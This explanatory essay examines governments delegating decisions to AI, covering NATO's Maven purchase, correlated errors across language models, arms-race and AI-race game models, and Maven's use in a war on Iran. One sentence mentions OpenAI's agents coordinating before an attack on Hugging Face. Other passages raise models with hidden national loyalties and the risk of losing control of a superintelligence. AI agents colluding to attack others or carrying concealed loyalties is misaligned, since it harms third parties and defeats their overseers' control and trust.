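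Shortly before its 2026 summit in Ankara, NATO announced that Maven was fully ready. According to Actualno, this meant the system was approved to run on NATO's secret network, though it still lacked some data feeds and trained staff. The announcement did not mention Palantir, Maven's developer, which Forsal.pl, citing The Times, attributes to a split among the allies. France and Germany have long been wary of relying on an American company for command systems, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands have chosen Palantir's software. Germany picked a French company, ChapsVision, instead, and France's domestic intelligence service recently dropped Palantir. Poland, by contrast, signed its own contract for Maven in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

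Palantir has told Europeans that neither it nor the American government can switch off NATO's Maven (Seyfferth 2026, *Palantir versichert Europa*). The German armed forces are doing without it anyway. Even if Palantir's assurance is true, the software still needs updates and repairs, which a supplier can withhold. NATO has reduced this risk somewhat by having its own engineers and programmers work on the system alongside Palantir's, according to the Joint Warfare Centre, which trains the alliance's staff.

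Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) pointed out that NATO's purchase of Maven came during disputes over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance. Most members were evidently more afraid of Russia than of depending on the United States. This supports the claim that rivalry drives states towards shared suppliers, but only within one side of the rivalry, since Russia will not buy Maven. If other alliances behave like NATO, the result will be two or three blocs, each with a common system.

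### Why governments want their own AI

Governments that fear losing access to foreign AI have good reason to. On the same day in November that the Commerce Department announced its 33 groups, it issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world now needs licensed chips if it will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips can provide. The limit also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. Advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now need a licence too, unless they are going to an American company that meets reporting requirements. Brazil's government may therefore find it easiest to rent AI computing from an American company,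 but the rule also gives it a reason to want an alternative.

A downloaded Chinese model is one alternative, but it could have hidden loyalties, favouring its maker's country in ways its user can't see. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that seemingly balanced answers can contain Chinese state talking points. American models have leanings too, which can arise without anyone intending them. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) found that models judge the same policy differently depending on which states endorse it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet reacted most strongly to Chinese and Russian endorsement of a security policy, while Google's Gemini marked policies down heavily even in an economic example.

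If Brazil's transport ministry asked an American model to compare two plans for a port, one of them with Chinese backing, it would get a well-argued report whether or not the backers' identities biased the model. The ministry could easily detect this bias by swapping the backers' names and asking again. Detecting a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances, such as a war, would be much harder.

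Many governments have responded with national AI programmes. GIGA describes India's IndiaAI mission, the European Union's effort to make more of its own chips, and Russian plans for joint research with China, financed by the bank Sberbank. But national programmes often contain foreign parts. In Japan, OpenAI owns half of the company that the technology group SoftBank set up to sell AI to Japanese businesses. The American export programme also lets a foreign company, in exceptional cases, supply the models or most of the hardware in a package for its own country. The programme calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise".

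Differences in language and law also push countries towards different systems, but less than one might expect. China requires its companies' models to embed socialist values, and the European Union regulates AI according to how risky its use is. A model that decides Danish benefit claims has to apply Danish law and read letters in Danish. But a Danish office can give a foreign model the text of the law, and the best models can already read Danish. These differences are therefore a strong reason to adapt a model but a weaker reason to train one from scratch.

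Chatham House makes the most developed case for a fragmented field. It argues that four trends could make it hard for one or two countries to dominate AI. Governments are spending more on defence, which helps AI companies grow in places such as Israel, South Korea and Ukraine. AI companies are working more closely with their own governments and armed forces, which makes foreign customers trust them less. Governments want to be self-reliant, even if they pay more for a less mature product. Finally, investors may tire of funding the largest models, which would shift attention to cheaper ones that are good enough.

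Chatham House calls these projections speculative and acknowledges that the United States and China are still firmly ahead in developing the most advanced AI. It expects smaller countries to do better at spreading AI through the economy and finding uses for it. That seems plausible, but it would not necessarily produce many independent systems. A dozen countries could each have a thriving defence-software company, and all of those companies could build on the same three or four models.

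### When one model serves many governments

Algorithmic monoculture, a term from the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan, is when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker, yet leave society worse off than if they had all judged separately and less precisely.

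Suppose five governments each use AI to judge whether an odd cluster of pneumonia cases is a new disease, and each model misses a new disease one time in ten. If the models' mistakes are independent, all five governments miss the disease only one time in 100,000 (0.1^5). Almost always, at least one notices and can warn the others. If all five use the same model, they all miss the disease one time in ten. Each government makes as many mistakes as before, but the others now make the same mistakes and can't warn it.

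Now suppose one model is better than the rest and misses only one new disease in twenty. Any government that switches to it halves its own mistakes, so all five switch. All five then miss a new disease together one time in twenty, 5,000 times as often as when they used five different, worse models. Each government chose sensibly, but none can restore the earlier level of safety by itself without accepting a worse model.

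Different models can make the same mistakes too. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if one model's mistakes don't help predict the other's and 1 if the two are always wrong in the same cases. If two models are each wrong in 10 cases out of 100, both are wrong in 1 case if the correlation is 0 and in about 6 if it is 0.56.

### How alike the models are

The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The study had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, pick the better of two answers to a question. Each model was right more than 90 per cent of the time on one standard test, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company.

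Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These models are old and much worse at forecasting than today's, which may behave differently.

Hossain and colleagues give a formula for how many independent sources a group of models is equivalent to. For *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). For the five governments, the formula gives the following.

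| Correlation between errors | Independent sources that five are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 5 |
| 0.2 (typical of human forecasters) | 2.8 |
| 0.56 (models judging answers, Hossain and colleagues) | 1.5 |
| 0.77 (older models forecasting, Spiro) | 1.2 |
| 1 (always wrong together) | 1 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares the errors that small models make in rough numerical estimates. When one model was asked the same question twice, its errors had a correlation of 0.91. When two different models were asked, the correlation was 0.59. On these figures, five governments that each bought from a different company would be only slightly better protected against shared errors than five that used the same model.

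Better models may also make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate pairs of models made more similar errors, even when the two models came from different companies and had different designs.

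Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If 20 countries used different models to select skilled migrants, many applicants refused by one country might likewise be refused by all 20.

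Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that such figures depend on what one counts as independent. Two students can both fail the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the similarity between models disappeared, and some pairs turned out slightly less alike than expected. However, they had to infer difficulty from which questions the models got wrong, so a blind spot shared by every model would be treated as a hard question. They found almost no similarity among OpenAI's models when they used only those models to estimate difficulty, and found more as they added other companies' models.

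The five governments miss the disease whatever makes the models fail together, but the cause affects what they should do about it. If the question is hard for everybody, neither another model nor an official will help. If the models share a blind spot because of how companies train them, a different sort of judge might catch the mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, much less accurate models. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the group's effective number of independent sources, from 1.9 to 3.8. But this is not a simple remedy, because three leading models voting alone still got slightly more answers right than the mixed group.

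Some leading models seem to err independently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' answers strayed on 62 tasks. Claude and Gemini, which did best, had a correlation of only 0.12, while most of the others averaged 0.90. In Spiro's forecasting test, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. The similarity between two models evidently depends heavily on the task, and none of these studies tested the kinds of decisions governments delegate.

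### Whether separate models could amount to one system

Even hostile states may have models that are more alike than they intended. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models, and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. One survey included questions on how far divorce or euthanasia can be justified. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made only a small difference.

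Haslett and colleagues had to leave out questions about security and political systems because there were no Chinese answers for comparison. Hostile states would probably disagree most on those questions and take the most care in training their models to answer them. *Geopolitical alignment* found differences on such matters even between American models. A Chinese and an American model could therefore give similar answers about divorce and quite different ones about Taiwan.

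Shared errors could still be dangerous between enemies. The three models in Spiro's study all overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If the two states' models had the same tendency when judging whether the other side was about to attack, each government would overestimate the danger, and a second model might only repeat the error. Officials share biases too, and Spiro suggests that the models learned theirs from people, although there is little evidence for this.

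Models that make the same mistakes are one system in the sense that they can all fail at once, but sharing mistakes does not give them a common goal. Two copies of the same chess program have exactly the same weaknesses, yet each still tries to win when they play each other. Likewise, two governments could give the same model opposite goals, and its copies would work against each other. One dominant system would need somebody or something able to direct the models in many countries towards the same end.

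Sharing a supplier comes closer to putting rival governments under one system's control than sharing a blind spot does. When a company updates a model that forty governments rent, it changes decisions in forty countries on the same day, perhaps without any of the governments noticing. A government that runs its own downloaded copy can test an update before installing it, or refuse it.

Models could also act as a single system if they began to coordinate, as OpenAI's agents did before their attack on Hugging Face. But those agents all came from one company, and two hostile states would have strong reasons to stop their agents from communicating with each other.

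## Arms races: how rivals delegate more and check less

Two hostile states can influence each other's decisions about delegating to AI even if their systems are completely separate, because each watches what the other does. If one lets software decide where to send its border troops, the other may do the same for fear of reacting too slowly. The first might then drop a stage of human review to regain its advantage. In this kind of arms race, each government delegates more to AI and checks it less because its rival has done so. The race can continue for years in peacetime without a crisis that brings the two states closer to war.

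Two states are in a race when each delegates more to AI because the other does, so each has less reason to continue if the other stops. Delegation can also rise in both states without a race. Suppose the share of benefit claims settled by AI rises from 5 to 20 per cent over three years in both Chile and Finland. If each government bought the software only because it had become cheap, neither was reacting to the other, and Chile would carry on even if Finland stopped.

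Smith (2020) explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that military spending poses the same problem. Two countries' budgets can rise together because each has a powerful arms industry, or because both fear a third country. Dieter Senghaas, a peace researcher, thought that governments mostly arm for domestic reasons and called the action-and-reaction account "highly dubious, if not completely false".

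### Richardson's equations

The standard mathematical account of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist better known in his lifetime for his work on the weather. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. They described, he wrote, "what people would do if they did not stop to think". If *x* and *y* are two countries' levels of arms, the equations are

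d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is how fast the first country's arms are growing. On the right, *k* is how strongly that country reacts to its rival's arms, and *a* is how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it. The constant *g*, which Richardson called grievance, pushes the country to arm even if its rival has no arms. The second equation describes the second country in the same way. Britain followed a rule of this type before the First World War, when it aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

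The equations can also describe delegation, if *x* and *y* are the shares of their decisions that the two governments leave to AI. Restraint then represents the errors, lawsuits and objections from officials that increase as a government delegates more. The constant push represents motives that would exist even without a rival, such as saving on wages.

Two equal states with a restraint of 1 and a constant push of 0.1 would each settle at 10 per cent delegated if they ignored each other. With a reaction strength of 0.5, a state that sees its rival at 10 per cent wants to be at 15 (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1). The rival answers with 17.5, and the steps keep shrinking until both stop at 20 per cent. With a reaction strength of 0.9, delegation rises from 10 to 19 to 27 per cent, and the steps shrink so slowly that both states end up delegating everything. The table shows the path if both start from zero,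 with time in years.

| Reaction strength | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 13% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 39% | 100% |

These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how strongly governments react to each other's delegation, or even what share of their decisions AI makes. The example illustrates how the same small push can lead to limited or total delegation, depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other. It also suggests that the two outcomes would be hard to tell apart early on, since the shares differ by only 2 percentage points after a year.

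If reaction is stronger than restraint, each step is larger than the last until delegation reaches the limit of 100 per cent. This happens only if both governments are nervous, because one calm government holds back both. For example, if one state reacts at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, the first settles at about 35 per cent and the second at about 27.

A third state can undo this. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them would be stable. Suppose three equal states each react at 0.5 to each of the other two. Any two of them alone would stop at 20 per cent, but with all three, each state's combined reaction to its rivals fully offsets its restraint. The constant push then raises delegation by 10 percentage points a year until nothing is left to delegate.

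Richardson tested his equations on the military budgets of the two alliances that fought the First World War. The budgets grew faster and faster between 1908 and 1914, as the equations allow, but purely domestic causes could have produced the same curve. The delegation example has the same problem, since two states with a constant push of 0.2 and no reaction to each other would also settle at 20 per cent.

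Later researchers looked for direct signs that one country's military spending responds to another's, and Smith reports that most surveys of their work find only limited evidence of a stable relationship. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to show one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. A race in delegation would be even harder to prove, because nobody publishes a count of delegated decisions the way governments publish their military budgets every year.

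### Human review as the slow step

The clearest evidence that competition reduces checking comes from AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how these companies are having AI agents do AI research, then review other agents' work, and increasingly decide what to research. Once AI does most of the work, the slowest stage is usually a person, and that stage limits the speed of the whole process. Anthropic reported that sessions with its model Claude are waiting for human input about 80 per cent of the time.

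On that figure, a ten-hour job contains two hours of work and eight of waiting. Halving the waiting cuts the job to six hours, and removing it cuts the job to two. Most of the speed a company can gain from AI therefore comes from taking people out of the process, which will be hard to resist if a rival has already done it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* argues that delay does the most harm when an early lead could become permanent, as the companies expect.

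Few government offices are in that position, but armed forces may be. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers careful use of AI in command increasingly essential to military strength, but also warns that officers could come to accept the system's recommendations by reflex. If an officer who used to spend ten minutes on each recommendation now spends ten seconds, the official record still shows a human decision every time. Competition could therefore lead governments to check far less without any change in the number of decisions they admit to delegating.

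*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this kind of race with a formula in which each of two economies values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Alignment work, which aims to make AI do what its users intend, slows the growth of capability, so both economies cut it to the minimum, and their AI outgrows people's ability to check it. This conclusion follows almost directly from the formula, which leaves out the harm that a badly checked system does to its owner. A government that expected such harm might behave differently.

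### The race to build AI first

The best-known model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), includes that harm. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

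The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The second team has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is then worth 1 − *e* to the loser. Or it can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is worth almost *s* − *d*. Cutting safety pays if

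*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*

The leader therefore can't be safer than *d*/*e* without tempting the other team to overtake it. It wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses that level, or 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.3, so it would cut its precautions and the leader would have to respond. If enmity is 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions, no matter how mild their enmity is.

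Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for more teams and for teams that know less. The table applies them to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, so skill can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
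| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger partly because they narrow the gap between the best two teams, and a smaller lead means less safety. The average gap is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Even teams that know nothing about capabilities take more risks when there are more of them, because cutting precautions hurts a team only if it would have won anyway. A team has a one in two chance of that with one rival and a one in five chance with four.

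Information about capabilities raises the danger because it changes what teams do only when they are nearly level. Two teams that know nothing about capabilities have to allow for the possibility that one is far ahead, in which case taking risks isn't worthwhile. If they learn that they are nearly level, the leader has to cut its precautions almost to nothing. Learning that one is far ahead makes no difference, because the leader would have been completely safe anyway.

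There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, two teams are safer if each knows both teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is then likely to be capable enough to win without cutting corners on safety.

### From building AI to governing with it

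Armstrong and colleagues wrote about building AI, but they suggest that their model fits any technology race in which reaching the goal first brings a large advantage. It might apply to governments that use AI to make decisions if the first state to automate its ministries could gain a lasting lead. The evidence for such a lead in civil administration is weak.

Human checks would also have to slow a government enough to decide the contest, and only the winner's mistakes would have to matter. In reality, every government makes its own mistakes, regardless of where it finishes.

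The assumption that a disaster hits everybody equally is the one that fits everyday government worst. Suppose a failure ruined only the state that caused it and left its rival free to finish safely in its own time. The second state would then get a payoff of 1 if the leader failed, and would gain from cutting its own precautions only if the leader's safety were above (1 + *d*)/(1 + *e*). With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster falls from 60 per cent to 20 per cent at an enmity of 0.5, and from 80 per cent to 40 per cent at an enmity of 1. The race is still dangerous, but a state that would be unharmed by its rival's failure has much less reason to cut its precautions.

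The original assumptions are more realistic for AI that warns of a nuclear attack, or for a state that hands its most advanced AI research to AI.

### When racing stops

In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts criticized this model for leaving out time, since teams choose their level of safety once and never adapt to what the others do. They proposed using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whatever has worked for others. Several teams of researchers have since built models that include time or a wider range of costs, and in many of them racing is only one possible result.

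*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The winner of the race gets *A* and the loser gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra risk. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning falls from one half to *x*. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*.

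Suppose winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 4 and the cautious country has a 20 per cent chance of winning. The gain from accelerating is then 1.8. If the shared risk reduces each country's payoff by less than 1.8, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it reduces the payoff by more, they are in a stag hunt, and both can hold back if they trust each other. In either case, neither country holds back if the other accelerates, because one accelerating country is enough to expose both to the full risk.

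In a longer version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until one succeeds, and they benefit from ordinary AI along the way. They find it easier to hold back when success seems distant and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends RAND's work to risks that build up over time and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

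In the model by Roussel and colleagues, one state's caution reduces the danger, so a state may pause even while its rival races. They assume that a state which wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. For two bitter rivals that are level and fairly sure superintelligence can be built, their formulas imply that both race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, both can pause if they trust each other. Above that range, each pauses whatever the other does. If the rivals are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

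*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race forever. If it is high, racing can't last. In between, they may either race or keep pace with safety research.

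Suppose the firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both go at full speed, and safety research moves half as fast. If both firms slowed to the pace of safety research, their profits would grow by 5 per cent a year, so slowing down would make them better off only if racing carried a risk of disaster of more than about 5 per cent a year. Even then, each firm might be tempted to pull ahead, though the prospect of the other racing to catch up helps discourage it. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

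Racing could make catastrophe much more likely, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting how much computing power each puts into research, the same labs would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between racing and coordinating is more useful than either figure by itself.

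Gan finds that most of the gap comes from the contest for the prize. Less of it comes from each lab ignoring the harm it may do to others, though how much less depends on which cause is removed first. As in the 2013 model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

These models seem to conflict on whether information about rivals makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that it usually makes one more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that firms are less able to hold back if they can hide their progress, because a firm can build a big lead before its rival responds. The difference comes mostly from timing. If teams choose only once, a team that learns a rival is close learns only that cutting corners could win. If they can respond to each other,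 a team that sees its rival speed up can do the same, so speeding up is less attractive. Governments adopt AI over years, so the second case is probably closer to theirs.

Gan considers having every lab publish its discoveries immediately, a more drastic step than letting rivals see each other's progress. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Rival states are unlikely to share military software this way, but they might share what they learn about preventing errors in a benefits system.

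If governments delegate enough, AI systems might also influence how hard they race. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading models chose between safe and unsafe development in a repeated race game. The models tended towards extreme strategies, while people's choices varied more. Delegation may also help, according to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that covers games in which a group must contribute enough to prevent a disaster. In one simulation, players did best in the long run by choosing a ready-made agent to play for them. The explanation for this result is tentative, and choosing an agent with a known strategy is much simpler than handing a ministry to a general-purpose model.

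In nearly all of these models, fear of a catastrophe is what stops the race. They therefore give more reason for hope about superintelligence than about ordinary delegation, where the worst outcome may be too small to frighten a government into holding back. But a government also has less to gain from ordinary delegation, so it has less reason to race.

### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Many writers object to the phrase "arms race". CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* objects that "AI is not an arm", and that people usually talk of an arms race to demand more spending or to criticise whoever is in power. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) argues that the phrase makes AI look like a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss, when much of its value is economic. If Finland's hospitals use AI well, for example, Chile's are no worse off. An article in Lawfare adds that "race" suggests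 a finish line. It argues that American leadership in AI brings some benefits, but that talk of a race makes these seem essential, so officials stop weighing them against the drawbacks as they would for any other technology.

The point about the finish line is a reason not to apply the 2013 model to governments, but it doesn't affect Richardson's model, which has no finish line. Smith observes that comparing even military arms races to athletics is misleading, because nobody can say where they start or end. The stronger point is that most uses of AI are civilian, which suggests that any arms race in delegation will be confined to armed forces, intelligence agencies and perhaps a few other bodies.

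A different objection is that unsafe AI harms the state that uses it. Han and colleagues point out that nuclear powers are generally in no direct danger from their own arsenals, whereas AI may endanger its creator. AI Impacts, a research group, compares the situation to a "Trojan horse race", in which cities race to pull in wooden horses before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. On this view, a rival's AI is a poor reason to build a more powerful one. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also disputes the argument that "if we don't build it, they will", and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence, such as that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, also imply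 that the race would be extremely dangerous.

In Richardson's terms, harm to the user adds to restraint, but only if the government notices the harm and cares about it. Australia's government took four years to do so with Robodebt. An army may not discover that its targeting software is unreliable until it fights a war, and by then its rival may have copied the software. This weakens the restraint, particularly in the armed forces, where competitive pressure is strongest.

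The main reply to all these objections is that governments act on what they believe, so a race can start even where there is nothing to win. Chatham House warns that a state which thinks it is racing may set aside ethical principles if an advantage seems urgent enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seems unacceptable. Mistaken beliefs can also make a mild race worse. Suppose two states would each settle at 20 per cent delegation if they judged each other correctly, but each overestimates the other's delegation by half. Each then delegates more in response to its overestimate, and both settle at 40 per cent.

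Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks, including competition between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts gave this competition a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carry on as they are. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses, which is a much lower threshold. With practical safety measures in place, the estimate for competition fell below 10 per cent, while those for AI-enabled weapons and extreme concentrations of power stayed above that level. The figures are opinions and cover companies as well as states.

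If mistaken beliefs can drive a race, it matters how governments learn about each other. Many rely on indexes that rank countries by their readiness for AI, and Chatham House reports that some states have made climbing the rankings official policy. One index gives having a national AI strategy as much weight as the share of people who use the internet. Others may count a city council that runs a decades-old algorithm the same as a large search service that uses the latest language models. A government can rise in such a ranking by publishing a plan and buying software, and its neighbours may take this as proof that they are falling behind.

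## Crises and war between states that rely on AI

A government that falls in an AI ranking can wait a year to see what its neighbours gain, but an air-defence officer may have only half a minute to respond to an attack. If a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at a kilometre a second, the missile will arrive in 30 seconds. An officer who takes 20 seconds to decide leaves the ship 10 seconds to shoot it down, while software that decides in one second leaves 29. The time taken by human review could therefore result in the loss of the ship, whereas for a benefit claim it delays a payment.

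### Why war rewards fast decisions

Speed matters in attack as well. Suppose a mobile rocket launcher stays in one place for 40 minutes. To hit it, a force must find it, choose a weapon and approve the strike in less time than that. If the launcher's crew then starts moving every 15 minutes, the attacker has to become faster. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that AI was helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

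The pressure is greatest when each side could cripple the other by striking first. A government that doubts its missiles or command posts would survive an attack has to decide before they are hit, even if it wants peace. If being the only side not to delegate would mean disaster, as in one version of the stag hunt described earlier, even a small chance that the rival will delegate is reason enough to delegate too. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, expects military planners to have "stronger incentives to rely on AI" when time is extremely short, as Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*.

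Most decisions in war allow more time. A government can usually take days to decide whether to start a war, and hours to decide whether to bomb a bridge. It gains from deciding faster only if its opponent would use the delay. The case for delegation is therefore strong only for a fairly narrow set of decisions, though armed forces that buy fast software may end up using it for others too.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

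Two fast systems can also drive each other to a result that neither owner wanted. The best-known example comes from the American stock market, and regulators published a detailed account of it in September 2010. At 2.32 in the afternoon, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tracking an index of large American companies, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

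High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but together ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, it sells 3,600, even though no new buyer has arrived.

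Other firms' software stopped trading because prices were moving so strangely, which left even fewer buyers. The Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes, and at its lowest was down 9 per cent on the day. The slide in futures ended when the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds, and most share prices had recovered by about three o'clock. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash the selling program caused. A British trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day.

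Something similar could happen in a crisis between states. Suppose two governments let software set the readiness of their forces, on a ladder of ten steps from routine patrols to a missile attack. Each program goes one step above the rival's last move, a rule that looks prudent by itself. If a patrol strays across the border, which counts as step one, one side reaches step ten after nine responses. Officials who took 12 hours over each response would get there in four and a half days, which would leave time for either government to telephone the other. Software that took ten minutes over each would get there in an hour and a half. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that President Kennedy's advisers spent 43 hours in recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

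The comparison with stock markets partly exaggerates the danger, because troops and ships move far more slowly than share prices, and most military software still only makes recommendations. It fits cyberattacks, air defence and missiles already on alert much better than it fits an army that needs a week to mobilise.

In another respect, the comparison is too hopeful. The exchange could stop all trading for five seconds, and officials later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No neutral body can pause two armies, and a missile strike cannot be undone. Firms that switched off their software deepened the crash because the market needed buyers. A state that switched off its program would instead slow the escalation, but it would be exposed while it waited to see whether its rival did the same.

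### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used the Maven Smart System, which NATO has also bought. The system flags likely targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Maven also used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Cooper said people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

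Accounts differ on how much the campaign depended on Maven. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In March 2026, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* described the extent of its use as unclear.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. AI probably accounts for only part of that pace. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the forces were working from a target list CENTCOM had long kept. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. We can't tell from these totals how many targets the same aircraft and missiles would have hit without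 Maven.

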